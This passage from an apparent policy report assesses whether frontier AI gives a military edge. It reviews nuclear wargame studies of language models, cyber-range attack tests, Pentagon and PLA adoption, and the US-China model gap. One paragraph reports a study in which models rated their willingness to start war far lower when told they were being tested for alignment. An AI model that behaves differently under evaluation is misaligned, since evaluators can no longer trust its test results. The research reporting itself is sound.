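Payne's games also had winners, which makes them unusually relevant to the claim that a better model brings victory. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games, then won six of eight against a deadline. GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17% of the open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne notes that the scenarios also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. None of the three models was consistently the best strategist, and a government that chose its adviser from the open-ended results would have chosen badly for a crisis with a time limit.

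League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, also simulated a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries. The models looked for ways out of the crisis in the first two rounds. In the third, the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models began using nuclear weapons. They concluded in *War on the Rocks* that the models had chosen "off-ramps until we changed the game itself".

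The largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and Scale AI, used single questions instead of games. It put 151 scenarios to eight frontier models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but threatening to use them in 8 to 22%. The models favoured nuclear options three times as often when advising North Korea as when advising the United States, which may partly reflect the two countries' actual policies.

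The answers were also unstable. When the researchers asked a model the same crisis question five times, all five answers matched in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, the model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not others. The study had no human baseline, so it doesn't show whether experts would have been more consistent. Consistent answers were not necessarily cautious, since Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

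### How far the games predict real use

A small chance of nuclear use per question can add up to a large one over a long crisis, which explains part of the difference between a rate below 2% and nuclear use in almost every game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two players choosing each turn. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one nuclear strike in 32 choices would be 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%. The choices in a real game are not independent, and the rest of the difference probably comes from the rules and goals.

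Models also respond differently when told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average rating from about 21 to 7, and the rating fell for every model. The largest influence on the ratings was the probability of success for 17 models without the sentence, and civilian casualties for 12 models with it. An army that tells a model it is being tested may therefore buy one that gives different advice in use.

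The bigger difference from real life is that no government is known to let a chatbot run a nuclear crisis. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argued in War on the Rocks that such games reveal little about a nuclear conflict that people control. None of these games measured a more realistic danger, which is that a model lists a nuclear threat among its options and officers who have come to trust its other suggestions give that option more weight than they should.

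Matlin (2026) points out in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that a wargame can expose a model's failures, but doing well in one does not show that the model is safe to use. Better evidence will be hard to get. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 research records and identified only 12 relevant papers on foreign policy. They note that states conceal their intentions, pursue several goals at once and never find out what would have happened if they had acted differently. They propose testing smaller tasks with clearer answers and leaving people to combine the results.

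### Cyber operations

Cyber operations are easier to test because an intruder either gets into a computer or does not. They also depend on writing and understanding code, a skill AI companies have worked hard to improve in their models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, sees cyberattack skills as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, a company that improves its model for civilian programmers also makes it more useful to military hackers, as the transfer claim requires.

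AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice attacks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small corporate network, and AISI reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to finish the attack.

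The most important condition for judging military value is that nobody was defending the network. AISI has described its ranges as lacking defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts, so an attacker had no need to avoid detection. A real intruder who makes no effort to hide may lose access before achieving anything. The simulated attacks also start with initial network access, so they leave out the work needed to gain it.

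GPT-6 Astra performed well enough in OpenAI's preliminary evaluations that the company could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI applies that label to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. Tests on real software and hardware suggest that the model still has limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that it solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, compared with 17% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the "Elite" class.

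This is still the best evidence so far for the strong version of the dual-use argument. The newer general-purpose model solved more than twice as many of the "Hard" challenges as the older one, and nothing in the drone or planning evidence shows such a difference between one frontier model and the next. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model six months newer could handle tasks about 2.4 times as long. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that later models exceeded the projections.

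American agencies already use these abilities. A New York Times report, *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), describes how the National Security Agency (NSA) kept using Anthropic's Mythos despite a Pentagon order to remove the company's products. The NSA both spies on foreign networks and helps protect American ones. Senior NSA officials argued that losing Mythos would make it far harder to find and fix flaws in the Pentagon's systems. The agency was also testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. A recently departed official said that stopping would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

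These officials know more than outsiders, but they were also defending a tool they wanted to keep. The report gives no count of flaws fixed or networks entered, and test results may not carry over to real operations. Chinese hackers had already penetrated American communications networks and power grids during the Biden administration, before models like Mythos existed. The value of a frontier model to a state is therefore what it adds to what skilled hackers can already do.

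### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The same model can help both attackers and defenders, since a flaw can be either exploited or repaired. Attackers have an advantage because they need only one way in. Defenders, however, can test their own systems openly, often have the source code, and need not worry about setting off alarms. They can also run a model on a program before releasing it, as the makers of Firefox could.

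Timing may decide which of these advantages counts for more. Defenders who get a model before attackers get an equally good one can use the head start to find flaws, repair them and install the repairs everywhere. If this takes longer than the head start, attackers can use what the model finds until the repairs are finished. With a six-month head start, a browser company that needs one month is safe from flaws of this kind, but an operator of old military equipment that needs 18 months is exposed for a year. A frontier model could therefore make a modern software company safer while leaving a water utility, or an air force with aircraft designed in the 1950s, in more danger than before.

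This supports the case for leading in AI, because a country that trails may have no head start, but it is a much weaker argument for haste. Defenders get their head start only if the developer gives them the model first, as Anthropic did when it released Mythos Preview to selected partners. Releasing a model to everyone at once reduces *h* to zero. Spending money to install repairs faster also reduces *p*, whoever has the best model.

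The military benefit of cyber attacks is harder to judge. Breaking into a headquarters network is useful if it reveals a plan or disrupts communications at the right moment. But if the enemy switches to another network within an hour, the gain may be small, and the attacker has revealed a method that might have been more useful later.

### What a fair test would need

A fair planning trial would compare three groups of experienced staff on problems they might face. One group would work without AI, one with last year's model or a good open-weight model, and one with a frontier model. DASH made something like the comparison between working with and without AI, but the strong version of the dual-use argument depends on how the second and third groups compare.

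That comparison would need a large trial. About ten plans from each group would usually be enough to detect a difference as big as 48% against 97%. Detecting an improvement from 70% to 80% by the usual statistical standards would take about 290 independent plans from each group, and more if the same staff wrote many of them. A two-week sprint could easily be too small to detect the kind of improvement one new model brings.

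Graders should not know which group wrote which plan. They should then have a human team play the enemy against each plan, because a plan that looks valid on paper may fail once the enemy moves its air defences. The final score should depend on whether the force reached its objective, how long it took, and how many aircraft and civilians were lost.

A cyber trial could follow the same pattern. Skilled human hackers would attack a defended network with and without a frontier model, while the defenders watched for intruders, cut off their access and repaired flaws. The researchers would count how many hours the attack kept the network's owner from doing something important, such as dispatching aircraft. They would also need to repeat the trial with the defenders using the model, because a government cannot tell from attack results alone whether to spend additional money on hackers or on repairs.

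## Checking whether a lead in AI reaches the armed forces

A country that builds a frontier model gains nothing from it in war until its forces have it on their networks, have connected it to their data, and have people who know how to use it. This would be true even if a fair trial showed that military staff write clearly better plans with the frontier model than with last year's model. The transfer claim assumes that the forces complete all three steps quickly enough for a lead of some months to matter.

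### Two accounts of technology and power

In one account, a country turns new technology into power through leading sectors, which are new industries that grow much faster than the rest of the economy. The country that pioneers such an industry sells to everyone else until they catch up, and can spend the profits on its armed forces. Cotton textiles in Britain during the Industrial Revolution are a standard example. With nuclear weapons, being first gave a country a direct military advantage, as the United States built them first and had a monopoly for four years. If AI resembles either example, the country with the best model already has most of what it needs to gain a military advantage.

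The rival account concerns general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These technologies keep improving, have uses almost everywhere, and need changes in other technologies before they bring much benefit. *Engines of Power*, by the political scientists Ding and Dafoe (2021), gives the example of factories. Replacing a central steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy, and the large gains came only after owners gave each machine its own motor. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on American manufacturing until the 1920s. On this account, the advantage goes to the country that spreads the technology most widely, whoever invented it.

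Michael Horowitz, who compares AI to electricity, argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that how quickly armed forces adopt an innovation depends on its cost and how far they must reorganise to use it. The aircraft carrier is one of his main cases. Britain commissioned the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by the Second World War the American and Japanese navies were better at fighting with carriers. A navy needed money for the ships and aircraft, and admirals who would let aircraft take over the battleship's job.

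### Electricity in Britain and Russia

Ding and Dafoe tested their account on the British and Russian armed forces up to the First World War. The Russian military sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than any other customer. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1904 it jammed the radios of Japanese battleships. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and too few skilled workers, and it imported critical parts such as high-voltage transformers. When the First World War cut off those imports, Russian industry could not replace them.

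At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. Russian troops also lacked the skills to encrypt their messages, so the Germans learned their marching orders and captured 100,000 men. Britain, with a much stronger electrical industry to draw on, broke German ciphers and tracked German submarines by their radio signals.

Russia was also poorer than Britain overall, which might explain the gap. Ding and Dafoe therefore looked at submarines, which had few civilian uses at the time and needed only a small group of specialists. Russia had 18 of them before the war, some as good as any foreign ones. The comparison is clever but imperfect, because the submarines depended on German engines that Russia could no longer get. Ding and Dafoe also accept that a single case supports only limited generalisation.

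Even in a country with a strong industry, the armed forces may be slow to adopt new technology. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

For AI, Ding and Dafoe expect armed forces to gain most from a wide pool of engineers who can adapt general models to particular jobs, and less from star researchers or the most advanced systems. This partly supports the transfer claim, since a strong civilian industry should help an army that can draw on it. The White House's promise of military benefits for whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" resembles this view. But a country can have a large ecosystem without the best model, or the reverse. The country also has to know what skills its forces already have. In a 2023 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Government Accountability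 Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce.

Horowitz has raised the possibility that military AI, if it stays close to commercial AI, will spread quickly to armed forces everywhere and narrow the gaps between them. Ding and Dafoe reply that an army does not electrify itself by acquiring one dynamo. The two theories differ on how fast laggards catch up, but neither implies that the inventor's own army benefits automatically.

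*Engines of Power* is weakest on timing. Ding and Dafoe wrote that if AI follows the pattern of electricity, its gestation period could last until around the 2050s. That estimate looks slow now that armed forces have used AI in major wars, and a footnote in the paper cites evidence that newer general-purpose technologies pay off sooner. However, early use in war does not refute the theory, because armed forces also used electrical technology early, with Russia jamming radios ten years before the Battle of Tannenberg.

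### Eight barriers

Jake Steckler's August 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment examines adoption in the US armed forces today. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, drew on his own service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defence companies and universities. He used autonomous drones as his test case, grouped the obstacles into eight barriers, and considered which would remain in a total war against an equal such as China.

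| Barrier | One of Steckler's examples | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Waymo's cars have over 500,000 hours of driving data, and nothing similar exists for battlefields | Money and talent would help, but perhaps not with the hardest problems |
| Cultural inertia | The Army spent a decade pairing helicopters with an ageing drone | Would give way after early resistance |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two separate offices managed the purchase of one Replicator drone | Would speed up |
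| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drones | Would be among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | American drone makers need Chinese batteries and minerals | Output would rise, but missing parts and costly labour would remain |
| Testing and evaluation | A naval drone helicopter first flew in 2013 and won clearance for operations in 2019 | Would shorten, but forces would still need some minimum of safety |
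| Integration complexities | A warship's captain postponed an AI update during fighting with the Houthis in 2024 | Would remain at large scale |
| Oversight constraints | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for clearance to attack | Some steps would speed up, but commanders would keep their authority |

The helicopter case comes from Steckler's own career. A commander said that teaming drones with Apache helicopters in Iraq in 2006 raised the mission success rate from 80% to as much as 95%. In 2014 the Army began pairing Apaches with the Shadow, a drone that was slow to launch and could not fly in weather that the helicopters could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed. The Army nevertheless named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. In 2024, months after announcing the end of the programme, the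 Army was still publishing papers praising the idea. Measuring adoption by counting the Shadows in helicopter units would have made the programme look successful.

Replicator fell short even though it had support from the top of the Pentagon. Because its money came through the services, its managers had to use existing contracts instead of faster ones. Units then received the drones without new doctrine for fighting with them.

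The best counterexample is LUCAS, a cheap attack drone that SpektreWorks reverse engineered from Iran's Shahed. The company, which has perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and American forces were flying the drone in combat less than a year later. New hardware can evidently arrive quickly when a small firm starts from a proven design. That is encouraging for the armed forces, but LUCAS is not an example of a lead in AI turning into weapons.

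Urgency helps less with training and integration. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine. The first arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently. The F-16 was well tested and Ukraine was fighting for survival, so an unfamiliar autonomous system could easily take longer. Steckler concludes that the systems American forces build, test and practise with before a major war will matter far more than what they improvise during it.

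Steckler does not estimate how many months each barrier adds, and interviews cannot show how common each problem is. He also acknowledges that autonomous drones are among the hardest applications. Software is cheaper to test and does not require a drone factory, so his evidence applies better to weapons than to a chatbot used in a headquarters.

### What the Pentagon's figures count

The Pentagon has adopted chatbots quickly, although the Army, as Steckler recounts, took twelve years to replace a fitness test. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, reports that the number of staff using commercial AI tools rose from 80,000 in December 2025, when GenAI.mil opened, to 1.5 million in June. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, puts the number at almost 1.7 million at the start of July.

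The later numbers are harder to interpret. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official, James Mazol, who said on 22 September that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about 500,000 of them used generative AI "pretty much every day". That would mean almost no growth since July, unless Mazol was repeating an old figure. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the higher figure given in its title. If the two figures count the same people, they cannot both be right, because one week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the system. Mazol put the workforce at 3 million and Rogelberg at about 3.5 million, so the daily users make up 14 to 17% of it.

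None of these figures measures what the users achieve. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that AI can cut the work on a report to Congress from 200 hours to five. Rogelberg cautions that the quality of such work remains in doubt. Even if the quality is excellent, saving 195 hours on each of the roughly 1,400 reports that Congress required in 2020 would free 273,000 hours, about a year's work for 130 people. That would be useful, but it would not noticeably strengthen the armed forces against an enemy.

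The July deadline for demonstrating the January strategy's main projects was a more useful test. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the department had missed the deadline and had not commented on the projects' status. A delay of a few weeks would prove little, and secrecy might explain the silence. But the demonstrations should have shown small teams adapting AI in near-operational conditions, which a count of users cannot show.

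In May the number of suppliers cleared for the most highly classified networks rose from one to eight. DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation* lists cloud providers such as Oracle as well as OpenAI and Google, so eight suppliers does not mean eight frontier models. Kane and Chaudhry add that the Pentagon has not made a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate the new suppliers' products.

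The Pentagon is also short of computing power. Stanley, its AI chief, called this a bottleneck in May, and in September he said, "We don't have the capacity." Steckler notes that the Pentagon has asked for $4.2 billion for AI infrastructure, which Congress had not approved by August. In the meantime, Stanley wants to use models of the right size for each job to save on running costs, so staff will do some of their work with smaller models even if the country has the world's best large one.

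Lack of trust also limits adoption, and the Pentagon set up a responsible-AI programme partly to address it. By testing systems and explaining their limits, the programme should reduce the kind of doubt that led the warship's captain to postpone an update. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that a GAO audit found the responsible-AI office had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, and 29 of the programme's 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April. The working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The audit itself, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, lists 378 reported uses of AI across the department as of February, or 126 for each person in the office, although the individual services carry out much of the work.

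Readers of such figures often mistake access to a model for a fielded capability. For example, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a platform built for "warfighter needs", but the platform mainly serves everyday work. Access lets a supply officer open a chatbot, whereas a fielded capability would let the officer's unit, say, reroute ammunition within an hour of losing a depot. For that, the software would need current stock records, the unit would need to have practised, and someone would need the authority to act on the answer. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs* lists six inputs that are all needed to get a useful AI tool to military users.

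### How quickly software arrives

Supporters of the transfer claim can fairly object that electricity and helicopters are poor comparisons. A navy had to rewire its ships to use electricity, whereas a headquarters already has computers and can use a new model as soon as security staff approve it. Commercial models can therefore reach military networks within weeks, as Anthropic expects and the January strategy requires. GenAI.mil's growth and the NSA's use of Mythos in the year Anthropic released it both support this view.

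First-time approval has often taken months or longer. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026 after months of security testing, and only for unclassified work. In late September, Mazol still described the spread of frontier models to secret and top-secret networks as yet to come, although Claude had already reached some classified systems. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* quotes Stanley as saying that the Pentagon can now choose a supplier in days, but that getting from a call for proposals to permission to operate on its networks "could be 18 months". Later versions of an approved product should get through faster.

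For example, suppose American models lead by six months and a rival's forces need 12 months to put a new model to use. By the earlier formula, L + *b* − *a*, an American unit that gets its model after one month leads in the field by 6 + 12 − 1 = 17 months, while a unit that waits 18 months has no lead, since 6 + 12 − 18 = 0.

Office work, writing code and much analysis can come close to the one-month case, because the user needs little more than a model, some documents and a computer. Cyber operations probably come closest, since most of the work is code and the newest models are clearly better at it. Analysts who handle secret intelligence can benefit as quickly, but only once a supplier has clearance for their network and the network has enough computing power. Stanley says that commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now get them in minutes, with targets already marked.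 He adds that the most successful organisations have changed how they work instead of just automating their old methods.

Weapons are much further from the one-month case, partly because cheap drones cannot run frontier models. Those models may speed up the design of a new missile or aircraft, but it still has to go through production, testing and training before units can use it.

Logistics is also a poor example for the reply, although planning software can help with it. According to Stanley, the Iran war showed that the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of its munitions. A model could help with this if the services gave it accurate, compatible records, which would also make last year's model more useful. In 2024, however, the manager of an Army AI project said the Army's data was "spread out all over the place" and unlabelled.

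## Comparing the United States with China, and how long a lead lasts

If American forces need 18 months to put a new model to use, that delay matters less when China's forces need two years. The value of a lead therefore depends on how quickly both the Pentagon and the PLA adopt new models, and outsiders know much less about the PLA.

### What the PLA is trying to buy

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there are no Chinese hit rates or target counts to compare with those from Ukraine and Iran. Analysts rely instead on tenders, patents, journal articles and parades. A tender shows that a military unit wants a product, and a contract shows that a company has promised to supply it, but neither shows that the product works.

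*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, is the largest published study of these tenders. It covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. PLA units asked for software to find American ships and submarines, tools to jam satellite signals, and programs to make deepfakes. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. None of the contracts was for a major weapon. Most were small, and many were due within three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. The dataset leaves out classified programmes, so it may miss the PLA's best systems, and it may also include many that failed.

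The PLA also wants decision-support systems for choosing targets and for predicting political crises from news and social media. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA hopes these systems will make up for weaknesses it sees in its own officers. This could easily go wrong, because officers whose judgment the PLA distrusts would have to notice the software's mistakes.

Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025, found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies had won most of the contracts. Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters could not verify all of these tenders.

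In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe some specific PLA requests. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a practice network for hackers that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack", and a third was for a DeepSeek system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic has gone further and said that the PLA has deployed DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms. That may be true, but a request for such a system does not establish it. McFaul and Bresnick also write that the PLA "is deploying" commercial models, although they acknowledge that their documents cannot support comprehensive claims about adoption.

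The evidence of use in weapons research is more direct. A senior engineer at the institute that designed China's J-15 and J-35 fighters said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, infers that the PLA has "very likely" used American models too, including some from Meta and OpenAI.

The PLA displayed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside crewed jets at the September 2025 parade in Beijing, The Decoder reports. The parade showed that the machines exist but not how much they can do without an operator. According to BusinessWorld, Reuters found Chinese patents and tenders for software that recognises targets and supports battlefield decisions, but could not establish whether companies had built all of the products.

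Chinese military researchers have been fairly open about DeepSeek's weaknesses. Experts at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy thought its R1 model was too large for small autonomous vehicles. They considered its V3 model more suitable, but found that it reasoned less deeply and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Others reported uneven delays, results that were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and tests too small to be statistically reliable. The Jamestown Foundation adds that some analysts fear an enemy could study or manipulate the open parts of the software. American officers would recognize most of these criticisms, which concern 2025 models.

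This evidence supports the first half of the rivalry claim, that China wants military AI and is paying for it. It does not show whether the PLA is ahead of or behind American forces in using the technology.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates published in 2026 put the best Chinese models between a couple of weeks and nine months behind the best American ones. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what was measured.

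The smallest estimates of the gap are usually given as percentages. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found the top American model led by 2.7% in March 2026 and described the gap as "effectively closed". *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) traces the 2.7% figure to a leaderboard called Arena. People who use Arena see two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one, and the votes are turned into ratings much like those of chess players.

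A percentage gap between Arena ratings means very little. If the leading model is rated 1,500, a gap of 2.7% is about 40 points, and people would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 to every rating would reduce the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes. Arena also measures which answers people prefer, and most of their questions don't involve military tasks such as breaking into an enemy's network.

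Other percentages are just as hard to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). That average is several times Stanford's figure for March, so the two clearly measure different things. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October.

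Critics of the race often cite an older figure for the gap between the United States and China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) used Stanford's 2025 index to show that the gap had fallen from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The fall did happen, but extending the trend would have wrongly predicted that China would be well ahead by 2026.

A lag in months is more useful because it can be used directly in the formula for a lead in the field. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to match scores that American models have already reached. Since 2023 the lag has averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

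In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that even a lag measured in months depends on the method, because scores jump when companies release new models. Suppose the best American model scores 150 in January, its successor scores 160 in July, and a Chinese model scores 155 in September. The Chinese model is eight months behind if the analyst counts from the January model, which it has passed, and two months behind if the analyst counts from the July model, which it has not reached. A straight line between the two American models reaches 155 in April, which gives a lag of five months.

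Real figures vary in the same way. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, since January 2026. Epoch AI also reports that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, 8 points would take about seven months.

Most of these estimates predate Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the month before, on Arena's text ranking and cost 40% less. On another ranking, it trailed only the two newest American models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

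Government testers found a much larger gap in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives its overall score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. This test deserves more weight than Arena in judging military strength, because a newer model has made the clearest difference in cyber operations. However, the result was preliminary, and Chinese companies have since released other models.

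By November the gap seemed more likely to widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that American restrictions on chips and distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Six months is a reasonable working figure for the end of 2026, with four and nine as the low and high cases. All of these estimates compare released models. A laboratory may have a better unreleased model, but it adds to military strength only if the armed forces can use it.

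### Open weights, distillation and theft

A developer that publishes a model's weights makes them available to every armed force at once. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after releasing the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights would take up 2.8 terabytes, and an army would need about 20 Nvidia H200 chips just to hold them in memory. A military headquarters could easily afford that much hardware, though it is far too much for a drone.

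Open release shrinks a lead over countries such as Iran or Russia more than it shrinks a lead over China. The leading American models are closed, and some of the best open-weight ones are Chinese. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.AI, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, though behind the American frontier. If open-weight models stay about four months behind closed ones, a country with no frontier laboratory can also be about four months behind, as long as it has the chips to run them.

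A closed model's abilities can still spread through distillation, which requires only the model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

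The savings from distillation can sound larger than they are. Elbaum writes that in 2023 Stanford researchers spent $600 to reproduce much of the behaviour of Meta's Llama, which cost $82,000 to train. But they started with Llama, so the $600 came on top of Meta's spending. A company that distils still needs a good model of its own, and the copy does not gain all of the original's abilities. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

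People close to the dispute disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. A delay at Z.AI gives the official's view some support. The company's next flagship model is behind schedule partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation, according to a source cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In the meantime, Z.AI has released GLM-5.4, an improvement on a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times as large.

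If the official is right, American restraint would slow China too, which would weaken the rivalry claim. But if the two people close to Chinese developers are right, China would keep advancing without American help.

Theft of a model's weights would shrink a lead fastest. The thief would have the whole model, including abilities its developer had never released, and would need only enough chips to run it. The lead in that model would disappear immediately, although the thief's armed forces would still have to learn to use it. One badly guarded server could therefore lose a government a six-month lead that it had spent heavily to gain. Officials explaining China's recent progress, however, have blamed distillation, not stolen weights.

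### What chip controls have done

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department justified the first rules partly by citing the risk that China would use the chips to modernise its armed forces. The controls are meant to preserve the US lead by slowing China's progress, since training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips.

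McFaul and Bresnick argue for export controls on military grounds. Chinese companies trained DeepSeek and many other models on American-designed chips, and the PLA now wants to use those models, so slowing the companies should eventually slow the PLA. The PLA also requests the chips directly. In May 2025, one of its laboratories requested 16 Nvidia H100s, which are subject to the controls, to help model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors.

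Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips and does not need them. The tenders show that the PLA is interested in these chips, contrary to what he suggested, but not how many it has. Many tenders require Chinese technology instead, and one of the larger suppliers in the Jamestown study builds its systems mainly on Huawei chips.

Export controls are unlikely to keep 16 chips from a determined laboratory, since a smuggler could carry that many in a few suitcases, but they have a better chance of stopping a company from collecting 50,000. Their effect on the PLA therefore depends mostly on whether they slow Chinese companies and whether the PLA would have put better models to use.

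The controls have made computing power scarcer for Chinese companies, which have responded by designing more economical models, buying Huawei chips, and renting American chips in other countries. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas, according to The Business Times. If its pace depended only on computing power, that would imply about half of its supply was abroad. This is a crude estimate from one company, but it suggests that renting had undone much of what the controls were meant to achieve.

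The Trump administration has also loosened the controls itself, letting Nvidia seek licences from December 2025 to sell the H200 to China. Supporters say such sales earn money for American companies and give Chinese companies less reason to switch to Huawei. These are reasonable commercial arguments, but an H200 that helps train a better Chinese model also shortens the lead that officials say the United States must keep. A government that believed the strong version of the dual-use argument would need a very good reason to allow these sales.

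In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau tightened the rules again, saying it wanted to stop companies from avoiding the existing restrictions by using data centers in third countries (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. It also requires licences for most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) adds that overseas data centers serving Chinese companies must identify their end users.

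Opponents of the controls can point out that Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind on average since 2023, despite years of restrictions. Supporters can reply that Chinese companies rented and smuggled chips throughout, and might have caught up without controls. Nobody can observe what would have happened without controls, but the new rule should provide a better test. If the companies lose their overseas computing power and still fall no further behind through 2027, the case for controls will be much weaker.

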